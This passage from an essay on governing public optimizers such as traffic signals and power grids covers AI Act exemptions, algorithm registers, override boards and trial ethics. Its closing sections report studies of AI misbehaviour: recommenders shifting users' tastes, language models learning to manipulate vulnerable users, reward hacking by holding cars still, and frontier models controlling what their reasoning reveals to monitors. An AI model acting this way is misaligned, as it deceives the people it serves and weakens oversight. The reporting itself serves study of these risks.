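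The exemption in the European Commission's *Article 27* matters more. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most other high-risk systems. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to each group, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. Such an assessment could have covered the effects on pedestrians before Pittsburgh switched on its signals. It would suit traffic control well because it considers groups, whereas the right to explanation applies only after a serious decision has affected an individual.

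The third exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 49*, which requires providers and public bodies to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. Public bodies must include a summary of their rights assessment. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database is generally open to the public, but safety components for road traffic go in national databases instead. Article 49 doesn't require those to be public. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect infrastructure from attack, but they could have kept technical details confidential and still published each system's objective and effects.

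Article 26 may still impose a duty to inform people. An organization that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people it is doing so, and point 2 systems aren't exempt. But it is unclear whether giving an approach a red light is a decision about the people waiting there. If it is, a sign on the signal post might be enough, and residents would then learn only that the system exists.

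High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. These could make signals safer and give regulators evidence to inspect, but they don't give residents a right to see that evidence.

None of these requirements applies to traffic signals yet. The July amendments postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For systems already in use by the December 2027 date, public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. An introductory note to the amendments extends this grace period to later units of the same model if the design doesn't change. So a city that bought new signals in 2029 could still have until August 2030 if the model had been on the market since 2026.

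The postponement doesn't explicitly cover the articles on registration and explanation. But it covers the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk, so the registration article probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027.

### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Some governments publish descriptions of their algorithms without waiting for the AI Act. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) calls Britain's standard one of the world's first such measures. Central government departments must publish a record for each tool within the standard's scope. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard for the rest of the public sector.

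Local authorities run most traffic signals, and the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* doesn't require them to publish records of the algorithms they use. Its examples are a program that scores people's eligibility for benefits and a chatbot that answers questions on a council's website, both of which deal with people one at a time. A traffic signal can affect far more people than either, but each of them only slightly.

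The Dutch Algorithm Register does include traffic signals. In the entry *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, the province of Zeeland describes signals that detect approaching vehicles through road sensors, cars and phone apps. The province names the supplier and gives an email address. The software decides in real time without a person approving each decision, but within limits that people set, such as the maximum green time. If conflicting directions are about to get a green light at the same time, a separate safety program shuts the controller down and the lights flash. The province also admits that it can adjust the settings slightly less directly than before.

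Zeeland's entry explains that a bus counts for more than a car and several cars may count for more than one truck. It doesn't give the weights or mention how much a pedestrian counts. South Holland's *(Intelligent) Traffic control installation (I-VRI)* explains priorities better. Ambulances can interrupt other traffic, while groups of cyclists or columns of trucks may get a milder preference, depending on provincial policy and the location. South Holland's entry also includes where to send an objection. Neither province publishes waiting times.

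So a Dutch resident can learn that these systems exist, what they are for, and roughly whom they favor. This is much more than Pittsburgh's pedestrians had, but not enough to tell whether the system made a particular corner worse.

The entries are also inconsistent. Zeeland and South Holland label their signals high-risk. The town of Velsen uses the same supplier as Zeeland and much of the same wording, but lists its *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)* under "impactful" algorithms. The town of Oss lists its *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation* under "other algorithms." Its text is nearly identical to South Holland's and refers to "the province's priority framework," although Oss is a municipality. Sharing a template saves small towns work, but their entries may end up describing another authority's policy.

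An entry can also give a false sense of security about privacy. South Holland writes that the position messages its signals receive are anonymous and can't be traced to a person, but the same entry describes data from phones and cars as potentially traceable. Both could be true if someone anonymizes the data before it reaches the signal, but the entry doesn't explain this. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told the infrastructure minister in *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024) that one municipality had been far from careful in its use of smart signals, and questioned whether the municipality needed to process personal data at all. The authority learned this by looking into the municipality's practice, and a register can't replace that kind of check.

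Zeeland expects its signals to have a low impact because people may not notice much difference. The signals have been running since April 2023, so the province could test this expectation by publishing how long drivers, cyclists and pedestrians waited before and after the change.

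## Who may object, pause or reverse the system

Suppose a province publishes its waiting times, and a resident finds that pedestrians at one corner now wait 15 seconds longer. To get the signal changed, the resident needs somebody who will hear the objection and has the power to act on it. The best-known legal rights to challenge software let one person dispute one decision, and they fit shared systems badly.

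### Rights for one person at a time

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decision-making. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, defines this as making decisions about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for a human reviewer and contest the outcome.

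A traffic signal meets almost none of this test's conditions. The software counts vehicles without needing to know who is in them, so it makes no decision about a named person. Like the AI Act's right to explanation, Article 22 requires a legal or similarly significant effect, which a single red light rarely has. If an engineer approves the timing, as with Google's Green Light, a human is also involved in the decision.

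Xcel's thermostat lockout comes closer to the kind of decision that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. The article might apply if a European utility automatically locked a named customer's thermostat in a heat wave. But the customer would need an answer within the hour, and the emergency would probably end before the review did. The GDPR may also change. According to Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus*, EU governments agreed on their position on a package of data-law amendments in October 2026, but the package was still a proposal in November.

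In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States needs an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. They model it on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing when an authority makes an important decision about them. One of their case studies is the American law that lets cardholders dispute a charge. A bank can reverse one customer's charge without changing anyone else's statement, but a city can't change a traffic signal plan for just one person.

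Each person's loss is also too small to litigate. Someone who waits an extra 15 seconds twice a day, 250 days a year, loses about two hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is $42, far less than a lawyer would cost. If 5,000 people use the crossing this way, together they lose more than 10,000 hours a year, worth over $200,000. The total might justify a lawsuit, but nobody has a good reason to bring one alone.

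Individual complaints are still useful as evidence. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. For instance, a wheelchair user's complaint about not being able to cross the street in time may reveal a badly aimed camera.

### Objecting as a group

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri call for several kinds of group rights to contest AI systems, because these systems affect neighborhoods and communities as well as individuals. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) give three conditions for collective challenges to work: people can organize, power is divided, and the public has independent information. They write about AI companies, but the conditions also apply to a crosswalk. A disability group could organize the objection, the council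 could overrule the traffic department, and volunteers with stopwatches could check the official waiting times.

One way people can object collectively is by commenting on an impact assessment, a study of a system's likely effects. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a dissertation on a civic right to AI in public space, cites a 2018 proposal under which agencies would assess a system before acquiring it, invite comments and publish the result. But before a system has produced any results, people can comment only on its goals, as Boston's parents did. A second round of comments after a trial run would probably reveal more.

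Courts can undo a decision, but they mostly ask whether officials had the power to make it and followed the right procedure. The main New York case was about whether the federal government could withdraw its approval, not whether $9 was a fair toll. A court would probably uphold a signal plan that a city adopted lawfully, even if the plan made pedestrians wait too long.

For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Kars Alfrink and co-authors made a two-minute film about an imaginary city car that uses a camera to find trash. In the film, residents who object get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and receive a decision. The researchers then interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants about what this would take in practice. One said that a court can look into a decision such as a fine because it affects a person's legal position, which a longer red light doesn't do.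 The city also has an ombudsperson and audit offices, but many of its oversight bodies respond only to incidents and can't investigate a system on their own initiative.

Alfrink and co-authors drew up five routes for objections, or "loops," from the interviews. In three of them, residents can contest a decision about themselves, the development of the software, or the policy behind it. In the other two, the city looks for patterns across all the appeals and passes them to its developers or its policy-makers. These last two suit traffic signals best, because 200 complaints, each too small to pursue, can together justify a new signal plan. One civil servant said the city tends to treat people who complain as difficult, when ten similar complaints ought to make it look for a fault.

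A serious drawback of relying on complaints is what the civil servants called "reporting inequality": Amsterdam's affluent neighborhoods report stray trash more often and get better service than officials consider fair. The city's trash-detecting cameras were meant partly to correct this. If the city adjusted the software whenever somebody complained, it could restore those neighborhoods' advantage.

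Practical help might reduce the gap. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* reports on 21 interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees, who had rented out their homes, wanted help understanding and challenging decisions. A city could pay an advocate to provide this help in neighborhoods where residents rarely complain.

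Citizen panels choose their participants, so they don't depend on who complains. Mushkani's dissertation proposes standing panels of 12 to 18 members, chosen mainly by stratified sampling so that they resemble the population. Members would meet quarterly and receive pay, childcare and translation. In the dissertation's studies of Montréal streets, group discussion brought people's views closer on some criteria but did not remove their disagreements, so a panel shouldn't have to reach consensus.

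Cohen and Suzor warn that whoever runs a panel can keep contentious matters off its agenda. For example, a traffic department could ask residents where to put walk buttons but never let them discuss how much weight to give pedestrians' waiting time. The dissertation's panels could block a badly framed project at the start, but once a system was running they would mainly recommend a pause and leave the decision to others.

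### A right to override

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes letting a civic board suspend an optimizer. The proposal has three levels and covers traffic signals, electricity and the heating of public buildings.

| Level | Who can act | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
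| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of equity, accessibility or service crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Material, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Any resident can request an override. Only the official or the board can order one of the two longer pauses, and they must cite a measurement that has crossed its threshold. Engineers can act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. Every override requires a public notice, a log and a report afterward. A board hold also requires a plan to reduce the harm.

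One of the measurements is a disparity ratio, which compares a designated group *g* with everyone else, *o*:

*D* = (*h*<sub>g</sub> ÷ *b*<sub>g</sub>) ÷ (*h*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *b*<sub>o</sub>).

Here *h* is the harm, such as the electricity a group went without, and *b* is a baseline, such as the electricity it wanted. If a shortage leaves 6% of the group's demand unmet and 4% of everyone else's, *D* is 1.5, which is above Mushkani's suggested threshold of 1.2 and would justify an override. Another suggested threshold is 30 minutes of lost access for a group within 24 hours. For traffic, an override can begin when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds, or when buses become too irregular.

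During an override, the system runs in a simpler fallback mode that its operators have tested in simulations and drills. For traffic signals, this is a fixed schedule with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses on certain routes. For electricity, the utility rotates power cuts, limits the disparity in cuts between groups, and exempts clinics and elevators.

Mushkani offers a proof that if the fallback keeps *D* within the limit at every moment, *D* also stays within it over the whole pause. The proof fails when the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose protected customers and everyone else each want 100 megawatt-hours a day, with the protected customers wanting 60 in the evening and the others 40. The utility cuts everyone's supply by 20%, but only in the evening. Both groups face the same percentage cut at every moment, yet over the day the protected customers lose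 12 megawatt-hours and the others 8, so *D* is 1.5. A board would therefore have to check the running total as well as *D* at each moment.

### What the override did in simulation

Mushkani simulated a day of electricity shortage with two groups of customers. Under the original controller, those with medical or accessibility needs bore 65% of the cuts, although, judging from the figures, they accounted for only about a quarter of demand. The override reduced their share to 19% without changing the total cuts, and *D* fell from 5.61 to 0.69.

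The improvement is so large partly because Mushkani gave the original controller a cost formula that put those customers at a disadvantage. Helping them more than doubled everyone else's unmet demand, from 27 to 62 megawatt-hours. At a *D* of 0.69, the other customers go without about 1.45 times as large a share of their demand as the protected group. That gap is probably justified if the protected customers depend on medical equipment. But the same gap in the other direction would have triggered an override, so the threshold protects only designated groups.

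The traffic simulation covered a grid of 16 intersections.

| Average | Original controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
| Deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

Each pedestrian gains 48.2 seconds on average, and each person in a vehicle loses 6. With *P* pedestrians and *V* people in vehicles, total waiting changes by

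6*V* − 48.2*P* seconds.

The override reduces total waiting whenever there is more than about one pedestrian for every eight people in vehicles. With 800 people in vehicles, it cuts waiting by about 81 minutes if 200 people are on foot, but adds about 40 minutes if only 50 are.

On any street above that ratio, the original controller was not minimizing total delay for everyone. Mushkani had designed it to maximize throughput, so the override made the street both fairer and more efficient. But a 30-day pause is a poor way to correct a mistaken objective, because the same controller could return on day 31. The city would do better to include pedestrians in the software's objective, which might serve everyone better than the fixed schedule.

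The traffic and electricity data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city. Nobody has tried the method in the field. The city staff and community groups who advised on it did not endorse any particular threshold.

The reported average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds is also puzzling. The fallback limits the pedestrian red to 60 seconds, so people who arrive at random should wait no more than about 30 seconds on average at one crossing. The reported waits may cover several crossings or include time before the override began. The one-in-eight ratio holds only if the pedestrian and vehicle figures describe comparable trips.

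The 60-second trigger could also make the system switch back and forth. The override cut the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 seconds to 55.9, which is below the threshold. If the city restarted the optimizer because of this, waits would climb again and trigger another override. A short wait under the fallback doesn't show that anyone has fixed the optimizer, so the city should restart it only after changing it and testing the change.

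### How people might misuse a pause

Organized groups could capture the board, and the most vocal people may not be typical, as the argument over Boston's protesters showed. Requiring a measurement helps, because a crowded meeting can't trigger an override by itself. But groups could still lobby over which corners count as sensitive and whom the disparity ratio protects. Mushkani's dissertation recommends transparent selection, term limits, conflict-of-interest rules and independent facilitators for its panels, and a board with the power to stop a system would need these safeguards even more.

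Mushkani mentions "strategic overrides" as a risk but doesn't analyze them. Homeowners who disliked a signal plan could seek a new 30-day hold each time the last one ended, and twelve in a row would suspend the plan for nearly a year without a vote. Requiring the council to approve any repeat would prevent this. Operators could also act strategically by arguing for thresholds so high that the system never crosses them.

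A pause can also take benefits away from a majority who never hear about it. Suppose 50,000 people a day pass through an area in vehicles and 2,000 on foot. At the simulation's averages, people in vehicles would lose 2,500 hours in total over a 30-day pause, while pedestrians would save about 800. Few people would come to a meeting over a six-second delay. The board might still be right to pause the system if long waits put frail pedestrians at risk, but it should publish both totals.

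Switching modes can itself be dangerous. A traffic signal has to finish its yellow and all-red intervals before it changes plans, and a fixed schedule that engineers wrote for the traffic of ten years ago could create queues that block an ambulance. When power returns after a cut, air conditioners and refrigerators all start at once and can overload the line again. These risks support Mushkani's rule that operators may use only fallbacks they have already tested. The fallback also needs regular updates, which a city may be tempted to skip because it rarely uses the fallback.

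Some systems are much easier to pause than others. A traffic signal can return to an older timing within minutes. Pausing new school hours in October would make families rearrange their childcare twice, so a board would have to act before the schedule took effect. A thermostat lockout would be over before any board could meet, and the engineers who could stop it work for the utility that ordered it, so the customer needs an override at home. A city board couldn't suspend a routing change in Google Maps unless a law gave it power over the company.

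### Trials and expiry dates

No city appears to have given a residents' board the power to suspend an optimizer. Mushkani's dissertation acknowledges that no municipality has yet taken its framework through a full cycle of buying, running, updating and retiring a system. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have evaluated little of the work on contestable AI with practitioners. Amsterdam has some parts of a contestable system. For example, people who appeal a parking decision can use a web page to see the data the city collected on their case. But civil servants told Alfrink and co-authors that moving a successful pilot into daily use can easily take three to five years.

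English councils already use a less ambitious power. Under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, they can close or rearrange a street by an experimental order that lasts at most 18 months. Residents can object during the first six months, when they can see the effects, but this works only for changes that are easy to undo.

An expiry date also changes which side needs a majority. Suppose four members of a nine-member council want to keep an optimizer, four want to end it and one abstains. The optimizer stays if it has no expiry date, because its opponents don't have a majority. If it has an expiry date, it ends, because its supporters don't have the majority needed to renew it. An expiry date suits a new system whose effects are uncertain, but it suits a toll less well once an agency has borrowed against the revenue, as New York's has.

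Regular reviews are useful even when nobody wants to end a system. Amsterdam's civil servants said that policy changes after an election but the city doesn't routinely update the software to match, so the software can keep applying the previous council's priorities. Contracts add to the delay, because the city's tenders typically run for three years and it often can't impose new requirements on a supplier until the next one. Mushkani's dissertation proposes contracts that include review dates, a right to pause and an expiry clause, with an earlier review if complaints cluster or the system's purpose changes.

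A council could review ordinary timing changes in batches and save separate votes for systems that impose large losses or are hard to reverse. Before each vote, it should check that the fallback still works, because otherwise it may have to renew a system it no longer wants.

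## What changes when the optimizer learns and grows more capable

When a council renews a traffic system, it relies on what it has seen the software do, but software that keeps learning may behave differently a week after the vote. A more capable optimizer can also use methods that a simple one can't, such as working out which drivers will put up with a detour. These abilities could make shared systems work much better, but they weaken safeguards designed for a program whose rules stay fixed.

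### Learning by trying things on people

A program can learn a lot in a simulator, as some signal controllers do, but a simulator contains only its designers' assumptions about how people behave. To learn how real drivers respond to a new route, the program has to send some of them along it. A common rule is to use the best option found so far nine times out of ten and a random one the rest of the time. A traffic light with 1,000 cycles a day would then use 100 of them for trials. If each trial made 15 people wait an extra 20 seconds, together they would lose more than eight hours a day.

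The best-known dispute over such trials concerns a Facebook experiment. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, describes how the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. The software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of their posts at random.

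When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, an effect of *d* = 0.02. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so this amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through social networks. But they only counted words, and people may match the tone around them without feeling any different.

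The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

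The tiny average effect is only a partial defense. Nobody knew the size of the effect beforehand. The only selection criterion given in the paper is viewing Facebook in English, so some of the 689,003 users were presumably depressed at the time.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

Facebook's software had always chosen which posts people saw, and each version was untested when the company introduced it, so it may seem odd to object only when the company compares two versions. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that many people do. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each participant rated the appropriateness of one of three plans from 1 to 5. Printing the checklist on every doctor's badge averaged 3.93, hanging a poster of it in every room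 averaged 4.35, and randomly assigning patients to one or the other averaged 2.74.

The pattern appeared in eight of nine subject areas, across 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

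Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert bothers 30%, and so does serving everyone peanuts, but assigning the desserts at random bothers 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of Meyer's scenarios, ratings averaged 3.48 for the experiments and an estimated 3.44 for each person's less-liked policy. Their paper *Critical Condition* reports six studies in which people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception or a lack of consent.

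In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the policy each person liked less. Yet while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

Nina Mazar and colleagues later ran seven online studies and concluded that experiment aversion was not robust. All seven used medical scenarios, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the one study that copied the original design reproduced its result. The aversion is probably real for some people in some settings, but it varies too much for a city to assume that residents will reject a trial.

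Operators can also use the critics' approach to test a trial, by asking whether people would accept each version as a permanent policy. Google's routing trial looks weak by this test because many drivers would probably object to a permanent hidden penalty on their usual road. The alternating days therefore weren't the main problem.

### When a public experiment needs consent

MacKay and Chakrabarti argue in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* that a government can run an experiment without consent if the institution responsible has the right to make policy on the matter and collecting the data does not infringe people's autonomy. If a government may impose a policy on everyone, then imposing it on half of them does not take away any choice they were entitled to.

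Ontario enrolled people in its basic income trial only with their consent, while Finland made participation in its trial mandatory because volunteers might have differed from everyone else. MacKay and Chakrabarti would let regulations waive consent only where asking for it is impracticable, since asking builds trust and gives participants some protection if officials make mistakes.

Under these conditions, a city can usually try new signal timings without asking each driver, but it would need permission to track people's movements through their phones. An agency without the power to adopt a policy permanently probably can't test it either, unless a body with that power approves. Tennessee's legislature gave this kind of approval in 1985, when it authorized and funded a trial that randomly assigned pupils to classes of different sizes. Google has no such authority over roads, so it can't rely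 on this argument and would need agreement from the drivers it diverts.

Even an authorized trial can be unfair. *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay, 2020) notes that random assignment also distributes benefits. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* describes a 2010 trial in which New York City randomly decided which applicants at risk of homelessness would receive help to keep their housing. MacKay proposes requiring "policy equipoise," which means that experts reasonably disagree about whether each version of a policy is better or worse for participants than the one they are entitled to.

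A learning optimizer can break this rule in two ways. It may keep trying an option after the evidence shows it is worse. It may also try an option that is promising on average but plainly worse for one group, such as a longer green for cars that is known to delay pedestrians. A council could deal with both by authorizing a range of trials in advance. For example, it might let the software vary green times for six months, as long as pedestrians' average wait rises by no more than 15 seconds at any crossing, and require the software to drop any option that measurements show to be worse.

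### Raising the score by changing people

A forecast about people can change what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use traffic as an example, because drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. Such a forecast can still come true. Suppose that drivers respond to an app's forecast for a road in such a way that

actual time = 48 − 0.5 × forecast.

If the app forecasts 20 minutes, so many drivers come that the trip takes 38. If it forecasts 40, the trip takes 28, and if it forecasts 32, the trip takes 32. Software that started at 20 and used each day's trip time as the next day's forecast would forecast 38, 29, 33.5 and 31.25, and eventually settle at 32. If drivers reacted more than twice as strongly, the forecasts would swing further from 32 each day.

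Once the forecast settles, the app's data no longer change it, but the traffic pattern may still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber. An operator that reports accurate forecasts may have shown only that its software predicts behavior the software itself produced.

A program has two ways to improve a forecast that influences people:

error after launch = error if people behave as before + change in error because they behave differently.

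An optimizer scored on prediction error can lower it by learning how people behave or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Suppose a navigation app is scored on how accurately it predicts arrival times. One road takes 20 minutes on average, but the app's best forecast is typically off by 6. Another road takes 24 minutes, with a typical error of 1. If the app moves everyone from the first road to the second, its typical error falls from 6 minutes to 1, but each driver's trip takes four minutes longer on average.

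Software can also change what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell simulated users whose tastes depended partly on what a recommender showed them. A recommender that learned to maximize long-term engagement moved users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers reduced this shift by estimating how tastes would have developed without such a system and penalizing the recommender when users' tastes departed from that estimate.

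The penalty requires someone to choose the path that counts as acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compared eight ways of handling changing preferences, and each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. People's preferences about roads and power grids already reflect the roads and tariffs they grew up with, so there is no obvious untouched preference to return to.

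A city can still avoid rewarding the wrong changes. If it scored a signal on pedestrian satisfaction, the software might raise its score by displaying a countdown that overstates the wait. People who expect to wait two minutes and cross after 90 seconds may be happier than people who expect one minute and wait 80 seconds. Scoring the signal on the actual wait would remove this incentive. A toll's approval rating may also rise because people have grown used to the toll, as probably happened in Gothenburg, so a program shouldn't get credit for every increase.

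### Measuring the power to steer

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a way to measure how far an operator can change people's behavior. If *d*<sub>i</sub>(*f*) is the expected change in person *i*'s behavior when the operator takes action *f*, its power over *N* people is

*P* = max<sub>*f*</sub> [*d*<sub>1</sub>(*f*) + … + *d*<sub>N</sub>(*f*)] ÷ *N*,

the largest average change that any available action could cause.

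Suppose 1,000 commuters cross a river each morning, 400 of them use the same app, and a change in its rankings would make 30% of those users switch bridges. That is 120 people, so *P* is at least 0.12. *P* could be higher, because another change might move more people. If a rival took half the app's users and didn't copy the change, the same change would move only 60 people. A regulator could measure this lower bound with a single experiment, without understanding how the software works.

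Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the idea to Google Search. They estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a shopping comparison site's traffic, based on experiments on how ranking affects clicks and assumptions about where the site gets its visitors.

In the theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, outside options reduce it, and personalization increases it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. But that kind of competition does little to protect residents of a shortcut town like Leonia, because two apps that both look for the fastest route will send drivers down the same street, and residents can't switch to an app that sends fewer. The measure also depends on whose behavior an investigator chooses to count. A large *P* isn't bad in itself, since an operator needs some power over traffic to clear a road for ambulances.

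### Steering people one at a time

A printed energy report uses the same basic comparison for every household, but a utility's software might learn that one household responds to money, another to comparisons with its neighbors, and a third to messages that arrive just before dinner. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for digital nudges that adapt to each person and keep changing as that person responds.

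Simion (2025), in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, argues that such systems are so hard to notice that people are unlikely to challenge them. Simion counts navigation apps among them because they shift noise and pollution onto neighborhoods that have no say. Navigation apps do this, but people easily noticed the traffic in Leonia. Personalization is harder to detect when each person sees only their own message and has nothing to compare it with.

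It isn't clear how much personalization adds to a language model's persuasiveness. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those details, it did about as well as humans. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalization made little difference, while training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

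The larger study is the better guide to average effects, though both studies measured political opinions after a conversation, not whether anyone used less electricity. If the larger study is right, the greater danger for a utility may be software that learns to persuade everyone with claims that aren't quite true.

Averages can also hide large effects of personalization on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. At that rate, an auditor who tested 50 accounts at random would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable users. An energy program could similarly send its most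 urgent messages to anxious retirees because they respond by turning off the air conditioning.

Researchers have already tested personalized persuasion on people without their knowledge. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that a University of Zurich team had used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments there. Some of the comments drew on personal details that software had inferred from users' earlier posts. After protests, the team decided not to publish its results.

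Personalization makes disclosure harder because the operator no longer has a single message or default to publish. It could instead publish the range of messages it allows, which groups receive each type, and how those groups fare. It could also bar the software from using signs of illness, debt or anxiety to choose a message.

### Good scores and bad results

Every score leaves something out, and a more capable optimizer is better at finding what's missing. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt show this with simulated traffic in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Their software controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded the software for high average speed. A larger neural network learned to get more reward by keeping its cars still so that they didn't slow the others. This raised the average speed but made the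 average commute longer.

Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 50 miles per hour. If they stay on the ramp, the other 18 travel at 60 and the average across all 20 is 54. The software therefore gets a better score when the two cars stay on the ramp, even though their drivers never get home.

Pan and colleagues also found that such behavior could appear suddenly as the software became more capable. A city that tested a small model and found it safe would therefore have weak grounds for trusting a larger one with the same objective.

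Proxies fail on real streets too. In December 2014, Uber's surge pricing raised the minimum fare to 100 Australian dollars as people tried to leave central Sydney during a hostage siege. The software had detected a jump in demand and raised the price to attract drivers, as it would after a concert. Uber soon offered free rides and refunds. The high price gave drivers a reason to come, but it also meant that the first cars went to people who could pay instead of those in most danger.

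Adding terms to the score helps only with failures that somebody has foreseen. A city should also keep some measurements out of the score, such as the longest wait on each approach, and use them to check whether the system achieves its aim. Fixed limits become more important as the software improves, because a capable optimizer can find unusual ways to trade one term for another but can't exceed a maximum wait that a separate controller enforces.

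### When separate optimizers meet

Two optimizers can each do their job well and still make traffic worse together. Suppose a narrow street and a wide one meet at a signal. The narrow street lets through 20 cars per minute of green, and the wide one 40. The narrow street is slightly shorter, so a navigation app sends most drivers there. The signal detects the longer queue and gives that street 80% of the green, which slows the wide street and makes the app's advice correct. The junction then handles 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 cars a minute. It could handle 36 if the shares of green were reversed and drivers divided themselves between the streets to match.

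Neither operator would see a mistake in its own data. A single controller for both systems could find the better arrangement, which is a strong reason to join them. Google's researchers hope for something like this but have not yet achieved it.

Language models could make such connections easier, because they can read a report, call other programs and give instructions in ordinary words. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations and from systems that give advice. In *LLMLight* (2023), Siqi Lai and colleagues gave a language model a written description of the queues at an intersection and had it choose the next green light. The model performed well against conventional controllers, but the intersections were simulated.

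In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used a language model to advise business owners. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down. If an agent could change traffic signals or tolls, its mistakes would affect everyone using the road, not just the person who asked a chatbot for advice.

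A model like Lai's also writes out its reasoning, which could help explain a learned controller's choices, but the written reasons may not be what determined them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. A city should therefore judge an agent mainly by logs of its actions and by street measurements that the agent can't alter.

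Connecting systems also makes them harder to pause. Four connected optimizers, for traffic signals, tolls, routing and car charging, can be on or off in 16 combinations. A fallback for one that works when the other three are running may fail when two of them are off. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the result if the council approved the signals, a state board approved the tolls and nobody approved the connection between them.

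### Rules that tighten as systems grow

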